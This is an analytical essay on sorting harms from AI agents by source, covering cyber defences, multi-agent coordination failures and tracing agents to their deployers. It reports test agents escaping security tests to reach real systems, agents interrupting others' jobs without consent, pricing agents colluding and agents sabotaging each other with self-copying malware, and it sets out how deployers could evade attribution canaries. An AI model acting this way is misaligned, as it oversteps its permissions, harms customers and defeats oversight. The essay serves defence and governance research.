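Suppose a hospital orders oxygen through a supplier's website that has a known flaw. A criminal could use the flaw to break in, and so could an agent that has gone beyond the limits of a security test, or one seeking to use the supplier's computers for its own purposes. Patching the flaw would stop all three from getting in that way. A second supplier would keep the wards running if the site went down anyway, or if a clerk's agent cancelled the usual order by mistake.

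A backup protects the hospital's own records in the same way, as long as someone has tested it and, unlike PocketOS, stored it where the agent can't delete it.

A defence can work whatever the source of a harm, as long as harm from every source has to get past it. Patching a flaw, for example, does not stop a clerk's agent that can cause harm without exploiting that flaw.

Defenders can also detect an attack without knowing its source. The security company Vectra AI points out in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* that OpenAI and Hugging Face each noticed the activity before they had contacted each other. Hugging Face's monitoring software had flagged many odd events that meant little individually. The attack became visible when the software linked them.

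### What the UK's cyber agency found

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents. The attackers combined software that security teams had designed for testing their own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools search exhaustively, learn from their failures and cost little to run. But the weaknesses they exploited were all familiar, such as forgotten keys, and the NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

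This strongly supports ordinary security, though it is the agency's judgement about attacks it knows of. The tools are noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, and quieter attacks may be missing from the sample. The security company Sophos adds in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that the use of AI often leaves no trace in a victim's records. The finding also concerns people who meant to do harm, so it doesn't by itself show that the same practices would stop an agent from causing harm when no malicious person is involved.

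Incidents at the AI companies are better evidence that defences should work whatever the source. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Cancelling those credentials would have blocked a criminal as well as a straying test agent. The UK's AI Security Institute had a worrying incident with an agent in one of its own tests, after it disabled the safeguards against misuse and let the agent use the open internet. According to *Cyber roundup*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, the institute considered human review and good security practice critical to limiting the damage.

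These cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that defences against misuse also work against misaligned agents, at least for break-ins. They don't show that known precautions are always enough, because OpenAI's agents also reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw that had no patch yet.

A week after its November post, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours. Against models that can find new flaws, taking an unnecessary service offline is safer than patching it, because it works even if nobody knows what the flaws are.

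### Whether defenders can keep up

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can find and fix flaws in their own systems first. They warn that restricting AI could take this advantage away. Some evidence suggests that defenders are using this advantage. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month.

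But finding and fixing a flaw protects nobody until organisations install the patch. Sophos reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway product, within 24 hours of someone publishing a working demonstration. Sandra Joyce, who heads threat intelligence at Google, told a US House subcommittee in June that industry standards built around human response times are too slow for this. She recommends AI agents that write, test and apply patches automatically (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). Google sells AI security products, so it has an interest in this recommendation, but the exploitation times support her point about speed.

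Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explains why automated defence is harder than automated attack. An attacking agent can easily tell whether it has succeeded, because an exploit either works or fails. Defensive work often has no such signal, and a mistake can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Chismon wants organisations to judge each automated action by how far it reaches, how much it affects, how critical the system is, and how predictable and reversible the result is.

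A patch can protect against harm from every source, but it can also cause an outage when nobody is attacking. Rushed patching already seems to have done some damage. In November, outages hit Microsoft 365, two airlines and the US National Security Agency, among others. US officials blamed neither criminals nor hostile governments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* (2026), the outages apparently resulted from efforts to patch flaws that AI had found.

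Kapoor and Narayanan now consider it plausible that more capable agents will shift the advantage to attackers, and they call for urgent action. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* is more pessimistic. It argues that defensive AI must obey the law while hostile AI need not, and that one decisive breach, in biosecurity for example, could make every other defence fail. Defenders also face this legal disadvantage against human criminals. The point about a decisive breach is more serious, but it assumes that an AI system could take over by winning in one area.

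### An agent with a valid password

An agent that a firm has set to work already has access to the firm's systems, while attackers must first gain it. In all three histories of the furniture retailer's wiped database, the agent had a valid password, so a fully patched server would still have carried out the deletion. An alarm for suspicious logins would probably not have gone off when the manager's agent logged in.

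An agent's access also tends to grow. Suppose a library lets an agent update its catalogue, then gives it members' addresses to send reminders, and later lets it waive fines. If nobody withdraws any of this access, a single misread instruction can affect all three. *Security after signatures*, by the security company Darktrace, summarises 2026 guidance from the US, the UK and their allies, which warned that agents accumulate privileges and can behave unpredictably. Darktrace sums up the advice as assuming that agents will behave unexpectedly and designing controls around that.

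Some of these controls don't depend on the source either. The library could cap the number of fines any account can waive in a day. Joyce recommends keeping agents in separate parts of a network and preventing them from raising their own permissions. In August, the NCSC recommended managed access, sandboxing, monitoring and human oversight for organisations running their own agents. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* describes these as one set of safeguards against both unintended and malicious activity.

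Narayanan and Kapoor also favour least privilege, so the problem of valid passwords refutes only a narrow version of their view that relies on keeping outsiders out. But least privilege still leaves an agent the access it needs for its job. If the library's agent waives 40 fines, which is within its limit, the cause could be a new policy, a misunderstanding or sabotage by an employee. The server can't distinguish these cases, because the difference depends on what the librarian wanted.

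### One mistake or three hundred attempts

A barrier that is good enough for an occasional error may be much too weak for an agent that keeps trying. Suppose it stops 99% of attempts. An agent that blunders into it once has a 1% chance of getting through. If an agent tries 300 different routes, and its chances on each are independent, the probability that at least one works is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

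If an alarm cuts the agent off after ten failures, the probability falls to about 0.10. This calculation assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. Repeating the same attempt 300 times achieves nothing if the defence against it is sound, so the calculation overstates the danger from an agent that repeats one trick, and it understates the danger from an agent that learns from each failure.

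Criminals' agents and OpenAI's test agents both kept trying, so a firm can prepare for repeated attempts without knowing the motive behind them. It can count refusals and suspend any account that gets too many. But a firm that has tested its barriers only against honest mistakes doesn't know how well they would work against repeated attempts.

The source matters more once a barrier has stopped an attempt. An extortionist may accept money or give up for fear of the police. Deterrence and bargaining don't work on a mistake, but a well-meaning user will usually stop the agent when someone points out the problem. If the agent is pursuing its own aim, the firm cannot rely on deterrence, bargaining or a user's instruction to stop, and may have to keep blocking the agent until someone shuts it down.

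### How far each measure depends on knowing the source

Knowing the source of a harm can mean knowing what kind of cause produced it, or knowing which person or account was behind it. A host can suspend an account without knowing its owner's motives, but a prosecutor usually needs both a suspect and evidence of intent. The table sorts adaptive measures by how much they depend on either kind of knowledge.

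| | Needs no knowledge of the source | Works better with it | Fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Cancel exposed keys; take unneeded services offline | Decide whether to vet staff more carefully or narrow agents' access | Threaten a particular culprit with penalties; correct the instruction that caused earlier harm |
| Defence | Patch flaws; separate networks; cap payments and deletions | Monitor permitted actions; choose who must approve them | Negotiate with someone threatening an attack |
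| Remedy | Keep a tested backup out of reach; switch to a second supplier | Decide when to reconnect restored data; warn others at risk | Recover losses from whoever was at fault |

Measures that work without knowing the source of the harm are mostly forms of denial, defence and preparation for recovery. They should come first in a firm's budget, because investigators often can't identify the source during the first hours of an incident.

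Some measures work better when a firm knows the source of the harm, but a firm that doesn't know can often prepare for the worst case. On the Monday after the deletion, the furniture retailer could suspend every agent, change every password and search for copies before reconnecting its restored database. This would be reasonably safe in all three histories, but if the manager's clean-up was the cause, the retailer would lose a day's trade that it could have kept by knowing the source.

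Worst-case planning can't replace knowing the source of the harm when a measure depends on it. A retailer whose records have been deleted, for example, can't sue everyone who might be responsible. It needs evidence of what happened, so it should store its logs where an agent can't erase them, before it knows which source of harm it will face.

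## The view that many harms come from no single agent or person

A retailer that stores its logs safely may be able to find out which agent deleted its records, and why, but some harms can't be traced to one agent or person. Many people and agents contribute to them, and none does anything that would be harmful on its own. Sorting by source doesn't account for these harms, because it assumes that each harm has a single source.

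Zwetsloot and Dafoe made an early version of this objection in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Analysts at the time usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both labels focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the system that behaved unexpectedly or the person who misused it. Structural causes are the earlier incentives and conditions that make a harmful step likely, whoever takes it. After an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

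One example is Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the unit. Replacing one engineer would probably have changed little if the next one had faced the same pressure.

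Still, someone switched off a brake, so the crash can also be explained by a bad decision. The objection is stronger when every step was reasonable.

### Sound instructions and a blown fuse

Suppose twelve households on a street each tell an agent to charge the family car by 9 a.m. as cheaply as possible. Each car draws 7 kilowatts for four hours, and electricity is cheap from 1 a.m. to 9 a.m. The street's fuse can carry 60 kilowatts of charging. Every agent starts at 1 a.m., because an early start leaves time to deal with a fault. Together the cars draw:

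12 × 7 = 84 kilowatts

The fuse blows, the cars don't charge, and freezers thaw along the street, including in homes without a car. If six of the agents had waited until 5 a.m., the load would never have passed 42 kilowatts and every car would have been ready on time.

No household intended harm, and no agent misread its task or had an aim of its own. The agents' actions followed from their instructions, so the case looks like faulty delegation, but it is hard to say whose instruction was at fault. If one household had told its agent to wait, the other eleven cars would still have drawn 77 kilowatts. The fuse can carry the load of only eight cars, so at least four households would have had to wait.

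Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures among agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether we want them to cooperate:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where we want them to compete, as in a market.

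The blown fuse counts as conflict in this broad sense, although nobody was hostile, because each agent was looking after a different car.

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers built the conflict into the experiment, it illustrates how agents that each follow sound rules can fail to coordinate, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

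Agents may be especially prone to causing harms that come from no single agent, because copies of the same model tend to make the same choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They sent it requests as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

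Small differences between agents can help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which a group of nine agents could complete all eight of its jobs only if at least six requests went to one option and at least two to the other. Giving each agent in a group a different number barely changed the overall split between the options, but the mix of choices within groups let nine of the 24 groups complete every job.

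### One agent each, or one for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured what a group loses when each user has a separate agent. In one of their four settings, four to sixteen researchers wanted to run jobs overnight on a shared computing allowance. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens (the chunks of text a model produces) but the allowance was 100 million, so some jobs had to wait. The score was the value of the finished work as a share of the highest value possible.

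| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent each, able to exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent each, no messages | 7% | 2% |

Many agents failed by doing nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI's and Qwen's models instead stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so a good result for the group can still be unfair to one of its members.

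Teams can also fail when all the agents work for one user. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The data made it impossible to meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between them. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a manager agent and eight coding agents built the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest.

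On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing that team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem once they had noticed it. Controlling for these three behaviours shrank the single agent's average advantage across the models from 24 points to 4. This is good evidence for the explanation on the sepsis task, but the link was weaker on the news task, and all the models were Anthropic's.

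People usually want an agent to stay within its assigned task, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did damage by going beyond theirs. But when every agent in a team stays within its own task, there can be nobody looking after the overall result. Working in a group can also make agents less restrained. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson thinks that messages between OpenAI's agents helped to spread the misconduct.

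A single company would normally set up a team of coding agents, so we can call a badly divided job faulty delegation and hold that company responsible. The case of the researchers with the shared allowance is harder, because each researcher delegated only their own jobs.

### High prices without an agreement

Collusion between pricing agents is the clearest case of a harm that no participant needs to intend. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest collusion.

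The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that profit was important, and the other pointed out that firms usually sell more at a lower price. Under both, prices settled above the competitive level, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The version that stressed profit led to higher prices, and to profits close to those of a monopoly.

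The agents' written plans suggested a reason. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected behaviour, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran the next round. The agents then set substantially higher prices. The main result also held with the newer GPT-5.2. The researchers point out that every merchant using such an agent could be acting in good faith while customers overpay.

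Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and tested three ways of bringing prices down. Garra measured collusion with an index:

Δ = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. It was 0.57 under the instructions that repeated the importance of profit. Warning the agents that someone was monitoring the market reduced it to 0.24. Deducting expected damages from the profits of firms that kept overcharging reduced it to 0.08, although nobody told the agents how the penalty worked. Adding a third seller, which set random prices around the old competitive level, pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for the new market.

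Garra ran each condition only seven times per version of the instructions, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the pattern makes sense, because damages and new competitors make high prices less profitable, while a warning does not.

### Losing influence gradually

Structural harm can also build up over years. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society's main systems through ordinary incentives, without a hostile AI system or a sudden breakthrough. Suppose a town council lets agents answer residents' letters, then rank their complaints, and eventually draft the budget. The agents do each job well and save money. Neighbouring councils do the same, so a council that refuses has to charge higher taxes. Fifteen years later, no official understands the budget well enough to change it, and agents rank any objections from residents.

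Nobody in this story decided to take influence away from the residents. No event is obviously the initial harm either, so it is hard to say where defence ends and remedy begins. The council could protect itself by having its staff draft every third budget without agents, but it would have to start while some staff still knew how.

Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in an existential catastrophe, a forecast that experiments on an overnight computing allowance can't confirm. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. If a council's agents stopped improving, the council might have less reason to hand over the next job. But agents good enough to draft a budget could still displace the people who used to draft it, even if AI never improved again.

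### Whether better instructions would be enough

Defenders of a three-way sort can reply that these harms consist of many small delegation faults. Each household could have told its agent to allow for the neighbours, and each researcher could have told theirs to give way to more valuable jobs. If they are right, correcting every agent's instructions should remove the harm.

On the street, this only partly works. Suppose all twelve households tell their agents to toss a coin to choose between starting at 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. The fuse still blows whenever nine or more agents choose the same time, which happens on about 15% of nights. Having odd-numbered houses start at 1 a.m. and even-numbered ones at 5 a.m. works every night, but someone has to make that rule for the whole street.

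Paliskara and colleagues tested the idea in three other settings. In a fully booked clinic, each patient's agent had to get an urgent slot by moving a routine patient, who then needed a new appointment. In a software project, four users wanted their corrections in a release, but the testing machines could not process them all in time. In group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the other agents had to respect it. The table compares these results with those for the sepsis program and the pricing agents.

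| Setting and measure | No fix | Better instructions to each agent | Change to the shared arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic: both patients get suitable appointments (Opus 5) | 71% | 95% | 84% with one agent for everyone |
| Software release: share of the best possible value (Opus 5) | 81% | About 97% | 92% with one agent for everyone |
| Group orders: failed runs that succeed when repeated (Opus 5) | 46% | Not measured on repeated runs; in new runs, house rules helped, but teams stayed well behind one shared agent | 73% if the platform blocks checkout until the agent has read its messages |
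| Sepsis program: cases caught | 59 points behind a single agent (Mythos Preview) | Telling every coding agent that it was responsible for safety didn't close the gap | A safety lead and a shared safety document closed the gap |
| Pricing: collusion index | 0.57 | 0.24 with a warning | 0.08 with expected damages |

The clinic and the software project support the reply. Instructed teams there even outperformed the single agent, though that agent had not received the same instructions. But the instructions came from someone who could see the whole system. The software agents, for example, learned the release manager's order of priorities, which no user could have worked out from their own correction. An instruction that gives every agent the same priorities is already a rule for the shared system.

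In the group orders, agents often checked out before reading the message with the special request. Clearer wording can't make an agent respect a request it hasn't seen, so a block in the platform is a more direct solution. The sepsis result is stronger evidence against the reply, because making every agent responsible for safety is the correction that follows from the reply.

In the pricing case, the merchants have little reason to correct anything. Instructions that mentioned the benefits of lower prices kept the average price below the competitive level with DeepSeek-V3.1, but GPT-4 agents with the same instructions still overcharged. A merchant who compared the two versions of the instructions would see that the one that left out these benefits earned more, even though it harms customers.

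We can still call each of these contributions a delegation fault if we expect people to anticipate what everyone else's agents will do. But we can't reasonably expect that of a household that doesn't know how many cars its neighbours own or how much current the fuse can carry.

### Rules, coordinators and limits

Measures against structural harm apply to the shared system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that different parties can take these measures depending on the setting. One organisation may govern all the agents, several may share an environment under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. A company that runs nine coding agents can appoint a safety lead immediately. A marketplace can require sellers to accept a limit on their agents before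 they join. On the open internet, a company may have to rely on shared infrastructure and collective action, which it can't arrange alone.

A named coordinator often helps. In the shared computing test, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own, and teams with a lead beat those without one at every size. When the lead was instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight even beat the single agent that served everyone. But in the group orders, letting only a lead check out worked about as well as running the test again. A coordinator also adds a new weakness, because an attacker who corrupts it can misdirect the whole team.

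A coordinating agent can help researchers divide a computing allowance, but in a market it could make things worse by helping sellers agree on prices, as a cartel does. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately, and even without one they matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Whoever designs the shared system therefore has to decide whether the agents should cooperate before giving them a way to do it.

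Limits on speed or number need less judgement. If the electricity company slowed every charger on the street to 5 kilowatts, the twelve cars would draw 60 kilowatts in total. Each would need 5.6 hours instead of four and would still be ready before 7 a.m. The company wouldn't need to know what any household had told its agent. A job queue could also accept one request a minute from each account. A limit on each agent would be easier to evade, because a user could start more agents.

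Limits also have drawbacks. A household with an emergency may need its car by 3 a.m., and a hospital's request may deserve to go ahead of others in the queue. Allowing exceptions means that someone must again set priorities, and everyone has a reason to call their own request urgent.

### A fourth category or a second axis

Google DeepMind makes structural risk a fourth area beside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. A separate category helps planners remember to look for it, but the category is awkward to apply when a harm has both a structural cause and an identifiable wrong act. Anthropic gave three agents the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about one another at first. Each order was reasonable, but the agents mistook one another's work for deliberate obstruction and sabotaged it, in some cases with self-copying malware. The incompatible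 orders explain the conflict, but the agents still chose harmful ways to fight it. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, so the same orders didn't have to lead to lasting damage.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective that applies to any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, we can ask how much incentives contributed to a particular harm and how much changing them would help, but it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. The Uber crash can be partly an accident and partly the result of competitive pressure.

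A second axis fits the evidence better than a fourth category. An investigator could record both the source of a harm and how many parties would have had to act differently to prevent it. In the case of the furniture retailer's database, only the manager who ordered the careless clean-up would have had to. In the street example, either four of the twelve households or the electricity company alone could have prevented the harm. Counting the parties this way also helps to identify who is in the best position to act.

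This axis applies to malicious use too. If a saboteur had sent the twelve agents a false price to make them all start charging at once, the source would be malicious use, but the limit of 5 kilowatts would still have kept the fuse from blowing. To handle the original blackout, the scheme must also let investigators leave the source blank. Otherwise they would have to file the blackout under faulty delegation and advise twelve households to write better instructions, even though the electricity company could have prevented it by slowing the chargers.

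## Tracing a harmful agent to the person behind it

When a single agent causes harm, the victim usually needs to know first whose agent it was. Suppose an agent books every pitch at a campsite for August, cancels each booking the day before arrival, and then books the pitches again. The campsite has the agent's messages, but the names on the bookings are false, and the network addresses they came from belong to a cloud provider with thousands of customers. The company hosting the agent's model has a customer account and a log of every prompt, but the bookings look like ordinary travel arrangements in that log.

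Chocron and colleagues call the task of joining these two halves agent attribution. Evidence about human attackers is split in the same way, and investigators can often piece it together from server records, payments and court orders. Chocron and colleagues think this process is too slow for agents, because one deployer can run many agents at once and each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations. Hugging Face, for example, waited about a week to learn whose agents had attacked it.

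### Planting a signal in what the agent reads

An agent has to pass what it reads to its model before it can act on it. Chocron and colleagues use this to get a signal, which they call a canary, from the victim's side into the hosting company's log. At the campsite, their protocol would work like this:

1. The campsite reports the bookings to an authority that hosting companies recognise, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team.
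2. The authority puts a canary in something the agent will read. The next booking confirmation could contain the reference PITCH-7QX4-M2.
3. The authority notes when the agent read the message and allows a margin on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks.
4. It sends the canary and the time window to every participating hosting company, because it doesn't know which one the agent uses.
5. Each company searches its logs for that window and ranks the sessions that match. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or give the authority the candidates for a legal investigation.

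Planting the canary is easy if the agent reads replies. If the agent only looks for targets, the authority has to guess where it will go next. For example, the authority could put a marked file on the next server in an attacker's path, with an alarm that records when someone opens it. A wrong guess produces no evidence, but it doesn't incriminate anyone else.

The booking reference is a *lexical* canary, which the hosting company finds by searching for the exact text. Any long text will work if no other session contained it at the time. Hugging Face could, in principle, have asked hosting companies to search for an unusual file name that the agents had already read on its servers. This would have worked only if OpenAI's search covered its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

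When the deployer wasn't trying to hide, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they put into a conversation or a server's response. Codes in web pages were harder to recover because many agents clean up a page before the model sees it. When another language model extracted the page's content first, codes in the visible text still reached the agent's model more than 60% of the time.

A criminal can defeat a lexical canary by having software reword every message before it reaches the hosted model. The booking reference would disappear, but the agent would still learn that the booking had gone through. Against this, the authority uses *semantic* canaries, which are features of the content that survive rewording, such as the writer's mood, the topic or the purpose of a web page. For example, the campsite might apologise in its reply, mention the weather, ask about arrival times, complain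 about a supplier and tell a short story about last summer.

Any one of these features is common, so the authority secretly draws a random combination from a longer list. The hosting company uses a trained classifier to count how many of them appear in each session, and reports a match if the count reaches a set threshold. In the tests on conversations, the list had 30 features. Suppose the authority draws five and requires three for a match. If the classifier made no errors, a deployer who removed 15 of the 30 features from all incoming messages would have a 50% chance of escaping. To be certain of escaping, the deployer would have to remove 28. The authority also chooses features that the agent needs for its task, so removing them should make the agent worse at it.

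### Detection rates and false matches

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries on conversations, on web pages, and on an agent that solved hacking exercises. The table gives the results with five canaries. "General rewording" means the deployer rephrases everything. "Targeted rewording" means the deployer knows the full list of features and tries to replace each one, without knowing which five the authority drew.

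| Setting | Canaries needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewording | False matches among unmarked sessions or pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewording evaded detection best in conversations, probably because a short message expresses each feature only once, while a web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text. Using more canaries made detection more reliable. In a test with nine, targeted rewording reduced detection in conversations from 100% to about 85%. It also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages, which a scammer would probably need.

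A deployer could instead discard every message that contains suspiciously many features from the list. This prevents a match, but at one strict setting it discarded 84% of ordinary conversations.

The false matches are a bigger problem than the percentages suggest. If 10,000 conversations are active during the time window, a rate of 1.5% produces:

10,000 × 0.015 = 150 innocent matches

With nine canaries and a threshold of six, the false-match rate falls to 0.2%, or 20 innocent conversations, but the search misses about a fifth of the marked ones. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a ranked list for someone to review. The authority could shorten the list by sending a second message with a new combination. If false matches were independent, about two innocent conversations in 10,000 would match both times, and the search would still find the right one about 93% of the time.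 They probably aren't fully independent, because a customer who complains about the weather and a supplier in one message may well do so again in the next.

These results come from the researchers' own test data, not from a hosting company's live logs. A language model wrote the conversations, and the false-match rate for the hacking exercises was measured on only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the canaries easier to detect. The method looks ready for a trial with careless deployers, where an exact code is enough, but against criminals it is better at producing leads than proof.

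### Where the trail ends

A search of hosting companies' logs won't find a deployer who runs the model on their own machines. The UK's cyber agency found that some attackers already use cheap open models. But Chocron and colleagues point out that serious attackers have also relied on hosted ones. A suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, and one person combined it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. As open models improve, attackers will have less reason to risk being traced through a hosted one.

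The protocol also depends on an honest hosting company that keeps its logs and searches them properly. A company might refuse, or operate where the authority has no legal power. It might also prefer not to discover that its own test caused the harm. Even a proper search can identify the wrong person if a criminal has stolen the account or bought access from an illegal reseller.

Searching the logs also affects the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Chocron and colleagues propose keeping the search inside the hosting company, so that the authority never sees unrelated sessions. The company would accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit their number and record them for audit. These safeguards are sensible, but a government could use the same method to find out which journalist's agent had been reading its website. How well they protect privacy therefore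 depends largely on who counts as an authority and who checks the audit records.

### Asking for a name in advance

How well tracing works depends on whether the account is in the person's real name. If the campsite's canary leads to an account opened with a false name and a prepaid card, the hosting company can close the account, but the police have little evidence of who opened it.

Banks address a similar problem through "know your customer" rules, verifying customers' identities to detect fraud and money laundering. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare these rules to what they call "thin" identification, which ties each action by an AI system to a human. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a "Know Your Agent" version for firms that deal with other people's agents. Firms would check, among other things, who operates the agent, which legal person is behind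 it, and what evidence links an action to a user's instruction. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that organisations admit only registered agents, since they would not accept an unidentified human workforce either.

An identity check proves that someone produced acceptable documents when the account was opened, but not who is using the account today. It also doesn't help the campsite directly, because the hosting company holds the name and the campsite still needs a way to connect the agent to the account.

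Identifiers would make agents traceable from the start. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares them to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance and accident records. Each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session, would have its own identifier, with links to documentation, past incidents and any agents it had created or that had created it. A campsite could then see that 300 bookings under different names came from one agent. It could block the agent and report it to the company running it, without learning the user's name.

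The links between agents matter when a deployer splits the work among several agents. In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, a user's agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam phone calls. Investigators follow the identifiers from a sub-agent back to the original agent and its user. The researchers expect only a modest benefit, because police could often trace network addresses instead, and identifiers would mainly save time. A scammer could also choose a company that doesn't issue identifiers.

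An identifier can also point to an innocent person, because an attacker might forge one or attach someone else's to their own agent. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating identifiers as conclusive evidence. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. For now, Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people.

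### Proving who gave the agent permission

An agent's identifier doesn't show that anyone authorized its actions. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents often act as their users in a way outside services can't detect. For example, if an agent logs in to a campsite's website with a customer's password, the campsite can't tell the agent from the customer.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and whether that person gave it the necessary permission. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons that let people log in to one site with an account from another. Their scheme uses three digital tokens:

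- **The user's ID token** comes from a login provider such as Google and identifies the person.
- **The agent's ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- **The delegation token** carries the user's digital signature, refers to the other two tokens, and sets out what the agent may do and for how long.

A father could sign a delegation token that lets his agent book one campsite pitch for up to £200 before Friday. The campsite's software would check the signature and refuse a second booking. South and colleagues note that limits on resources still apply if the agent is tricked or misaligned, as long as the service enforces them.

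Tracing gets harder when the father's agent hands the booking to a travel company's agent, which passes it to a third. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace the permission back to a person. The campsite might correctly verify the last agent and still not know that the booking came from the father.

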